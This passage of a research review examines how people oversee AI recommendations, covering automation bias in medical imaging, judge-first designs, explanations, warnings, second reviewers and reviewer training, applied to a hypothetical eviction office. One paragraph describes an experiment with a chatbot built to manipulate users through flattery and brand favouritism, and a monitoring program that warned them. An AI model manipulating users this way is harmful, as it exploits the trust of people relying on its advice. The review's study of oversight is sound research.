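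In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how consistently people apply the military rule of proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academic experts, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, while the citizens did less well at both. But the experts and officers were far from agreeing on the value judgement of how much harm was too much. Israeli officers, for example, tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

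This suggests that training in the principle may not be enough. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 legal experts, likewise found that judgements of proportionality respond to relevant facts. People can notice these facts and still weigh them differently. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the study by Statman and colleagues, concludes that the wide disagreement among experts in that study casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a programme director at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards.

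The hospital evidence mostly concerns whether people interpret the same criteria the same way. Emeruwa (2023), in *Critical Care in a Healthcare Crisis*, tested a University of California policy that sorts patients into six priority categories by how ill they are and which chronic conditions they have. In 139 assessments of real patients, a doctor from the study team and a member of the hospital's clinical staff, usually a nurse, each applied the policy to the same patient. Their agreement on the category was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.4 poor.

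Raters often agreed much more on single items in the policy. Agreement was 0.90 on the most severe class of pulmonary hypertension and 0.88 on cirrhosis above a set severity score. It was zero on "moderately severe chronic lung disease", which the raters marked four times between them, never for the same patient. Four cases are very few, but Emeruwa plausibly suggests that the raters disagreed because the policy doesn't define "moderately severe".

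Precise wording did not always help raters agree. The policy defines severe chronic lung disease partly by exact breathing test results, yet agreement on it was only 0.58. Emeruwa, who took part in the study, notes that doctors are more likely than other staff to know where to find those results in the records. If that explains the disagreement, the question was clear but some raters couldn't find the answer. This is a good reason for the eviction office to write down where each fact is, as well as what it is.

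Questions can improve on unaided judgement, at least a little. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, doctors ranked patients for intensive care, first by their own judgement and then with an algorithm that asks a series of questions. Agreement was 0.51 when they used their own judgement and 0.61 when they used the algorithm. They agreed well on three of the questions (0.74 to 0.84) and much less on a fourth (0.52).

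An average agreement score can also hide the cases on which raters disagree. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested an ambulance triage scale on 30 written cases. The raters agreed completely on three cases, but on nine they used all four levels of urgency between them. Before the eviction office relies on its questions, it could ask a few caseworkers to answer them separately for a dozen difficult files, then rewrite any questions that get different answers for the same file.

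Rewriting won't help if the caseworkers want different things. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts often disagree on hard triage decisions because their values differ. One medic might treat several moderately injured people to save the most lives, while another might devote all their resources to the worst injured. The researchers' project, for the US defence research agency DARPA, builds profiles of such preferences so that an AI system can give each person advice that matches their own.

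That may make people more willing to trust the system, but it would be a poor way to keep an organisation's promises. Two caseworkers would get different lists, each reflecting the caseworker's own priorities, and neither would have much reason to object. The office should set the weighting where it has made a commitment.

### Does a list of questions reduce ethics to box-ticking?

People who study research ethics committees have argued for years about how reviewers should use a code of ethics. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* says that checklists help committees deal consistently with common problems, and that this success has led some to suggest that committees should only check whether a study follows the code. The paper argues against this because new research keeps raising ethical problems that committees have to work out as they go. *Ethics review, reflective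 equilibrium and reflexivity* describes opposing criticisms of committees, some that their decisions are idiosyncratic and others that they turn ethical principles into prescriptions.

The eviction office's questions could fail in the same way. Suppose a woman who lives alone applies for help with her arrears. Her papers are in order, every household with priority already has a grant, and the system rates her chance of clearing her debt as good. Every answer supports paying her. But she mentions on the phone that her violent former partner has found out where she lives. The grant would pay off her arrears but tie her to an address she needs to leave, a risk nobody considered when writing the questions.

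An open question at the end of the list might catch it: "Would anything about this case make the decision hard to defend to the applicant?" The caseworker answers yes and takes the file to the senior caseworker, who may be able to put the money towards a move.

An open question brings back some of the disagreement that the fixed questions were meant to reduce. A caseworker who thinks the warehouse worker was rude could use it against him. The office can limit this risk by letting her use the question to refer a case to a senior caseworker, but not to refuse anyone herself. The senior caseworker then sees her reason and can reject it.

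The University of Pittsburgh made a stricter choice by forbidding triage officers to bring in principles of their own. That makes sense when a decision about someone's life has to be quick and the hospital wants to keep out personal views of whose life matters more. But the designers of its rules were worried about box-ticking too, so they left out any list of illnesses likely to kill within a year, which staff might apply as a blanket judgement without assessing the individual. They also want a separate team to review the results periodically for unintended disparities, such as differences by race or disability. Such a review can find a fault in the criteria that no triage officer would see from one patient.

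Nobody seems to have tested whether an open question catches conflicts that a fixed list misses. Reviewers could easily come to treat the question as a formality and write "nothing to add" on every file. If the senior caseworker kept the referrals and went through them every few months, the office would notice this fairly soon. The next version of the list should ask directly about violence at home if several referrals involve it.

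## Why do skilled reviewers accept bad recommendations, and which review steps help?

A list of questions helps only if the reviewer stops to answer them. In experiments, doctors who can read a scan well enough on their own often accept a wrong reading from an AI system. Researchers have tested several review steps that might prevent this, but almost always on AI advice that was factually wrong. A few experiments on biased advice about mental-health emergencies come closer to testing advice that conflicts with an organisation's commitments.

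### Why people accept wrong advice

One reason is anchoring, in which people who see an answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it. Suppose a caseworker at the eviction office would put a family's chance of clearing its debt at 60% after reading the file. If she sees the AI's estimate of 35% first, she may settle on 45%, even if she reads the file just as carefully.

People may also look for less evidence. The couple with the disabled son had a score of 95%, so a busy caseworker might not phone them, and would then never hear about the father's lost job. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. The mother of two could easily suffer from an error of omission, because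 a caseworker who reads only the list of people to pay will never open her file.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that they were searching those images differently. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

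A reviewer may also look at all the evidence, reach the right answer and then abandon it because the system has a better record. This can be reasonable. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 96% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22 cases in 100, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. But if a fault cuts the system's accuracy to 50%, a doctor who still believes the 96% figure will keep deferring to it, even though they will now disagree on 50 cases in 100 and the doctor will be right in 40 of them.

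These causes need different remedies. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has decided should reduce anchoring, and it makes the reviewer look at the evidence at least once. It doesn't reduce deference, because the reviewer can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the system's.

Most experiments can't show whether anchoring or confirmation bias leads reviewers to accept bad recommendations. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that a pure anchor, such as a patient's number in the queue, has no bearing on the diagnosis. A suggested diagnosis also gives the doctor a hypothesis, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms a hypothesis they already have. An AI recommendation nearly always gives the reviewer a hypothesis too, so a fall in accuracy after wrong advice could come from either bias.

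### Does experience protect reviewers?

In the best-known experiment on automation bias among specialists (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

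*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy or waiting for the next annual screening.

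| Task and reviewers | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

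In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop is measured against their accuracy with correct suggestions, not with no suggestions, so part of it reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. As Sánchez notes, real systems also make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on these readings. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Reviewers might be more watchful with a system that is often wrong, or they might trust a system that is rarely wrong too much to notice its mistakes.

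Wrong advice barely affected the advanced residents' performance. There were only ten of them, and they worked from written reports that already described the findings, so they didn't have to search an image. That may be why they were less affected than the experienced radiologists. The early-stage residents had the same reports but did much worse, particularly with cancers. When the AI rated a malignant case as low risk, the share of them who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%.

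Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

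Experience therefore seems to help with factual errors, but relying on it alone would be unwise. An organisation can't rely on reviewers' stated trust either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study of mostly nurses, who on average trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement.

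### Does it help to judge first?

If reviewers anchor on a recommendation, an obvious remedy is independent first judgement. In this review step, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the recommendation and can change the decision afterwards.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made the idea popular with *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

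When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the designs. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

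Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, participants were about as accurate with the three designs as without them, picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the designs, they presumably made less use of its good advice. They handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for an organisation that wants staff to use such a step every day.

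The experiment supports judging first less strongly than its reputation suggests. The 48% figure combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. In addition, the participants were online workers with no expertise in nutrition and little at stake.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran a harder test, with medical participants and a malfunctioning AI system. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened first, gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

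The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equalled the catch rate, the share of faulty recommendations that reviewers override. The catch rate was 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

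People who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer often gave up right answers. Their first answers stayed about as accurate from the first block to the last, but their final answers got worse. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. If so, the problem was that people deferred to the AI, which judging first can't prevent.

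After the experiment, only 12.5% of them reported the system's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, the system was right 90% of the time, and participants scored 81% with its help. Following its wrong advice could explain at most ten errors in every hundred answers, so at least eight or nine more came from rejecting good advice.

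The study has important limits. Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that the system was failing, so nobody can tell how much of that block's result came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the confusing pictures. Real faults are also likely to be subtler than a fall to 0%.

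The gap between 52% and 65% is also uncertain, because scores varied widely within each group of 24. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but with that much variation, chance alone would produce a gap this large in a single block a little less than one time in ten. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm.

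People sometimes have good reasons to change a first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's output. Some changed a grade because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A manager who saw only how often people revised their answers could not tell these reasons apart.

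Judging first also takes time, and reviewers under time pressure can anchor on their own initial decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes earlier studies in which people in a hurry tended to stick with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. One of those studies suggested that showing the AI's recommendation first may better balance speed and accuracy when time is short.

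Even so, a hospital might want to record first judgements because they could help other people notice when the AI is faulty. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants' first answers must have disagreed with the AI's on most sounds. Someone comparing the two across a whole clinic could have spotted the fault long before most individual doctors did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction. They add that deciding unaided may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

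### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation should help a reviewer see where a recommendation goes wrong, if the reviewer reads it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check the AI's answer when checking is worth the effort. On this view, a good explanation makes checking easier. A marker on a mammogram does this well because the radiologist can look at the marked spot.

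A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check. Sánchez points out that checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided, and suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with spotting abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis. In one trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested whether the difficulty of checking caused this result. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) also report that people defer more to an AI when its advice is harder to verify.

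People may also take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content. In the meal experiment, the people who followed the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time had all received an explanation. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate how often the model was right.

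Explanations may not stop reviewers from agreeing with an AI too easily. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave 263 people with no medical training simulated emergencies in which they had to decide whom to treat first. Explanations affected their trust most when the AI had made the same choice as they had. This was a pilot study, and it measured trust, not whether people caught mistakes.

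Stating the system's uncertainty has had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure, but these participants did no better than those who saw only an explanation. Warnings that the AI can be wrong look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings weakened a biased AI's influence on people's decisions.

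The timing of a warning may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. When a separate program monitoring the conversation showed a warning during the chat, participants went along with 54% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 72% when there was no warning. A briefing before the chat had no clear effect on how often participants complied, although those who were briefed seemed to spot the manipulation more often. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

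### Written reasons

Many organisations ask reviewers to write down why they accepted or overrode a recommendation, hoping that people will think harder if they have to justify themselves. But in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, participants who had to write a reply when the warning appeared complied with the chatbot about as often as those who had no warning. The paper suggests, without having tested either idea, that writing took up attention people needed for judging the message, or that people talked themselves into the chatbot's suggestion.

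A reason on a case file differs somewhat from a written reply to a warning, because a colleague or an appeal panel may read it later. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the system recommended it" should not count as a reason. This would make disagreements between doctors and the system visible in the records, and could be worth doing even if it doesn't improve the decision at the time.

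The rule should cover acceptances as well as overrides. If the eviction office asked for a reason only when a caseworker overrode the system, accepting its recommendation would always be less work, and a caseworker with 50 files left would have an incentive to agree with it.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can catch more faulty recommendations than one if they don't miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer catches half. If their misses are unrelated, the second will catch half of what the first missed, and together they will catch 75%. But if both miss the same cases because they saw the same persuasive recommendation, the second reviewer will add almost nothing.

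A second reviewer who sees a colleague's decision first may simply follow it. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second reviewer should therefore probably decide without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. The two reviewers can then discuss the cases where they disagree, much as Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, combined double reading of mammograms with consensus discussions.

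A large breast-screening trial in Sweden also bears on whether every case needs two people. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

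The breast screening trial shows that an organisation can sometimes use AI to save human effort without missing more cases. But it compared two ways of running a whole screening programme, so it didn't measure how often a second reader corrects a colleague who has accepted a wrong AI suggestion.

### Which steps could work for conflicts with values?

The experiment closest to a value conflict tested how an AI system should word its advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to call for medical help or the police in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often if the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the system only flagged something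 about the case and left the choice to them, their decisions stayed unbiased.

*AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which people received biased advice about mental-health emergencies. Steps meant to make them think harder did not reduce the effect of the bias.

None of these experiments gave reviewers an organisation's commitments to uphold, so any conclusion about which steps would help is an inference. Judging first may help more than the heart-sound results suggest. A doctor who hears a murmur has to wonder whether she is wrong when a 96% accurate system classifies the sound as normal. A caseworker who knows that two children live in a household has no such reason to doubt herself, because a system can predict debt very well without any information about what the office has promised.

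The first judgement could also be much simpler. Before seeing the ranking, the caseworker would only have to record whether each household includes a child or a disabled member. If the system then recommended refusing the mother of two and paying the warehouse worker, she could see the conflict from her own notes.

This would work less well for commitments that need weighing, such as keeping people housed for the long term. The score could still anchor her view of what a grant would achieve, and she might doubt her own estimate, as the doctors did. A caseworker who is confident in her judgement may also be wrong. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment readily overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences.

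Descriptive advice looks promising for the office too. The screen could show that the mother has a 35% chance of clearing her arrears, without adding "refuse". But leaving the decision to the participants in the emergency experiment was safe because they were unbiased to begin with. This was not true of Allegheny County's screeners before they had their tool, and advice that didn't change their judgements would have left the racial gap in investigations in place.

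Stating the system's uncertainty would probably do little to help reviewers spot value conflicts, and might send them to the wrong files, because the system can be both confident and correct that the mother is unlikely to clear her debt. An ordinary explanation would also miss the conflict, since it would list her arrears and irregular shifts but not the promise to put children first, which played no part in the score. Explanations should be more useful for exposing a bad reason that did affect the score, such as the landlord's lawyer.

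A second caseworker could help by checking a sample of the refusals, rather than the list of people to pay, and asking whether each refusal breaks a promise. This could bring up the mother's file even if the first caseworker had not noticed her.

A warning at the moment of decision may be the best safeguard for a firm promise that depends on a fact in the file. The office's software could compare the payment list with the application forms and warn the caseworker when she is about to pay a household without priority while refusing one with it. Gaudeul and colleagues' general warning about discrimination did not make people more selective, but this warning would identify two households and the promise at stake, and the caseworker could check it in a minute.

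But the software could only warn her about what the forms contain. The retired man's form still shows him living alone, so his refusal wouldn't trigger a warning. The office would keep its promise to his granddaughter only if someone phoned to ask who lives there now.

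## What kinds of training make people better reviewers?

A caseworker will phone the retired man only if she suspects that his form is out of date. Training might teach her to suspect this, but reviewers often get little or no training, as Kawakami and colleagues found in Allegheny County.

Experienced people seem to review AI work more carefully. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals using AI. The experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while the novices more often pasted the output in or checked it superficially. But the ways of working that preserved people's own understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

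An office can't wait years for its new caseworkers to become experts, so it matters whether a few hours of training can partly substitute for experience. Nearly all the experiments on such training concern factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis. One experiment, on child-maltreatment screening, comes closer to conflicts with values because it is about using knowledge that the system lacks.

### Courses and warnings

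Many organisations would probably start with a general course on what AI can do and how it goes wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken such a course. The 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The 44 doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

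*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who got error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who got some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others can't have been misled by advice they never read, so the errors must have lowered scores more among the doctors who did read it.

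Twenty hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Another trial by Qazi's team, described by Qazi's university, LUMS, has the same problem, because all 58 doctors had taken 20 hours of training, including on how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those who used conventional online resources. This is good evidence for giving trained doctors an AI, but we can learn little from it about the training. Testing the course would require giving the same faulty advice to doctors who had taken the course and doctors who hadn't.

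A general course also leaves out what a reviewer most needs to know about the system she is checking. A caseworker could learn that AI systems are sometimes biased without learning that her own list puts families with large arrears near the bottom.

Making people warier is not enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems and estimate numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that showed where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly. A course that teaches only suspicion could likewise lead caseworkers to reject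 more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

Some teachers now follow lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students were taught about AI's capabilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

### Does it help to see the system fail?

The best evidence that practice can improve reviewing in ways a warning can't comes from a study that predates today's AI. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey asked 88 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The students first spent about four hours learning to find faults without help, and had to pass a test. They then got an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. They could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. The researchers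 told everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The other half saw only correct diagnoses until the end of the session, when the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before accepted this diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Both groups had heard the same warning, so seeing an earlier failure made students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

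The benefit of seeing an early failure may not last long. For some students, the final error came after five correct diagnoses, about half an hour into the work. Six of the 22 who had never seen a failure accepted it, and none of the 22 who had seen one did. For other students, the error came after 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours. Three of those who had never seen a failure accepted it, as did two of those who had. These numbers are too small to show that the effect had faded, and students who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly throughout the two hours, looking at 97% of the information they needed, compared with 92% for the others.

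Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. A caseworker could likewise open the mother's file, scroll past the names of two children and click "refuse". Trainers should therefore ask reviewers what they found, as well as whether they looked.

People also seem to learn quite specific lessons from a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a similar simulation with 24 students. During training, half of them worked with an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards what they had missed. The other half heard only that such failures could happen.

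When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group apparently learned as much from a single failure on the job as the second group had learned from training. Training is useful because the first failure then happens on a practice case, where it harms nobody.

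Later in the same session, the aid raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, and those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students practised with false diagnoses instead. They checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but didn't look for faults any more often when the aid raised no alarm.

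In the eviction office, the wrong score given to the couple with the disabled son is like a false diagnosis, and the refusal of the mother of two is more like a missed alarm. If caseworkers learn as these students did, practice with wrong scores won't lead them to look through the refusals. It may help even less with broken promises, where the score is right. This last point is a guess, because the students dealt only with technical faults.

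The influential review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training. It says that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits the spacecraft experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students still accepted the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail, and practice with the wrong kind of failure didn't help at all. But training that cut the share of reviewers who accept a bad recommendation from 20% to 5% would still be useful, as long as the organisation kept its other safeguards.

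### Learning where a system goes wrong

People check more after seeing a failure, but they could save a lot of effort if they also knew where to check. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to teach people a system's regions of error, which are groups of similar cases that it tends to get wrong.

Their method assumes that people decide whether to trust an AI by remembering similar cases. If they can't recall any, they rely on what they believed before. A trainee therefore has to learn from each example both whether to rely on the AI and which other questions that lesson applies to. If the AI gets a question about orchids wrong, it might be bad at all of biology or only at flowers.

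An algorithm picks the teaching examples one at a time. For each possible example, and for each possible size of the group around it, the algorithm calculates how many mistakes the person and the AI would still make together if the trainee learned that lesson. It then adds the example that removes the most mistakes. In the strictest version, where every case in a group calls for the same decision, Mozannar and colleagues prove that the result can't be far from the best possible:

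L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best) + (1/e) × L(none)

Here L is the expected loss, or roughly the rate of mistakes, with the chosen examples, the best possible examples and no examples, and 1/e is about 0.37. If people would make 20 mistakes in 100 without training and 10 with the best examples, they would make at most about 14 with the chosen examples. This limit holds only if people learn the way the method assumes.

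For each example, the trainee first answers the question or lets the AI answer it, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, the trainee sees two contrasting examples, one where the AI makes the same kind of mistake and one that looks fairly similar but where the AI is right, along with words typical of the group. Finally, the trainee writes down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geography."

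Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty of the workers went through nine teaching examples, and 25 of them wrote down the right lessons. Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, and 11 wrote rules that made no sense. A simpler method, which highlighted important words but offered no contrasting examples, taught the right lessons to only 14 of 50 people.

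In the test that followed, people who had done the training and people who had not both scored 58 out of 100 on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the training, because the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the trained group had to rely on what they had learned. Training did help people recognise when to answer for themselves. Trained people scored higher than untrained people on the questions they answered themselves (68 against 58), but lower on the questions they handed to the AI (51 against 58).

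The people who had written the right lessons scored 63, and the other trained people scored 54. Careful people may both write better lessons and give better answers, so this gap doesn't show that the lessons raised scores. Even the people who had written the right lessons often didn't follow them.

The method might work better if the examples suited the trainee. In computer simulations of learners, the method came within about 6 points of ideal accuracy when the algorithm had information about where each learner was likely to go wrong. Without that information, the gap was about 13 points. The algorithm had no such information about the online workers.

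These workers also took the test straight after the training, with their own rules still on the screen. Real systems rarely fail in such clear patterns, although failures that break a promise can. At the eviction office, the conflicts will be among priority households with large arrears or low incomes, so trainers can find teaching examples there without an algorithm.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

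AI can also help teach the job itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, where 576 medical trainees learned to tell cancerous from harmless lumps on lung scans. All heard a one-hour lecture, then watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In some workshops, each scan showed the AI's outline of the lump, the probability of cancer it gave and seven measurements. In others, the same instructor taught the same cases without the AI's output.

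In the first experiment, 336 trainees classified 30 new scans, with or without the AI. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly. The researchers also calculated how accurate the trainees would have been if they had voted in groups of three.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the test | Average accuracy of one trainee | Accuracy of three trainees voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 70.5% |
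| Yes | No | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop were about 3 points more accurate when they worked alone, so they had learned something they could use without it. When they had the AI during the test, they overrode 16% of its sound recommendations, compared with 23% for trainees who first used it in the test. Trainees who had the AI only during the test found about 8 percentage points fewer of the cancers than trainees who never had it. Those who had it in both the workshop and the test showed no such loss.

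He and colleagues argue that the workshop also made trainees better at rejecting wrong advice, but their evidence is weak. If a probability above 50% counts as a prediction of cancer, the AI was wrong about five scans, and trainees from each workshop caught about two-thirds of those errors. The two groups differ only when the researchers raise the cut-off to 95%. The number of judgements they report implies that the AI then counts as wrong about 13 scans, including at least eight cancers that it had rated as more likely than not. A trainee who saw an 80% chance of cancer and diagnosed cancer was agreeing with the AI, but this analysis counts that as a rejection. The workshop seems to have taught people to trust good advice, which is useful, but not to catch errors.

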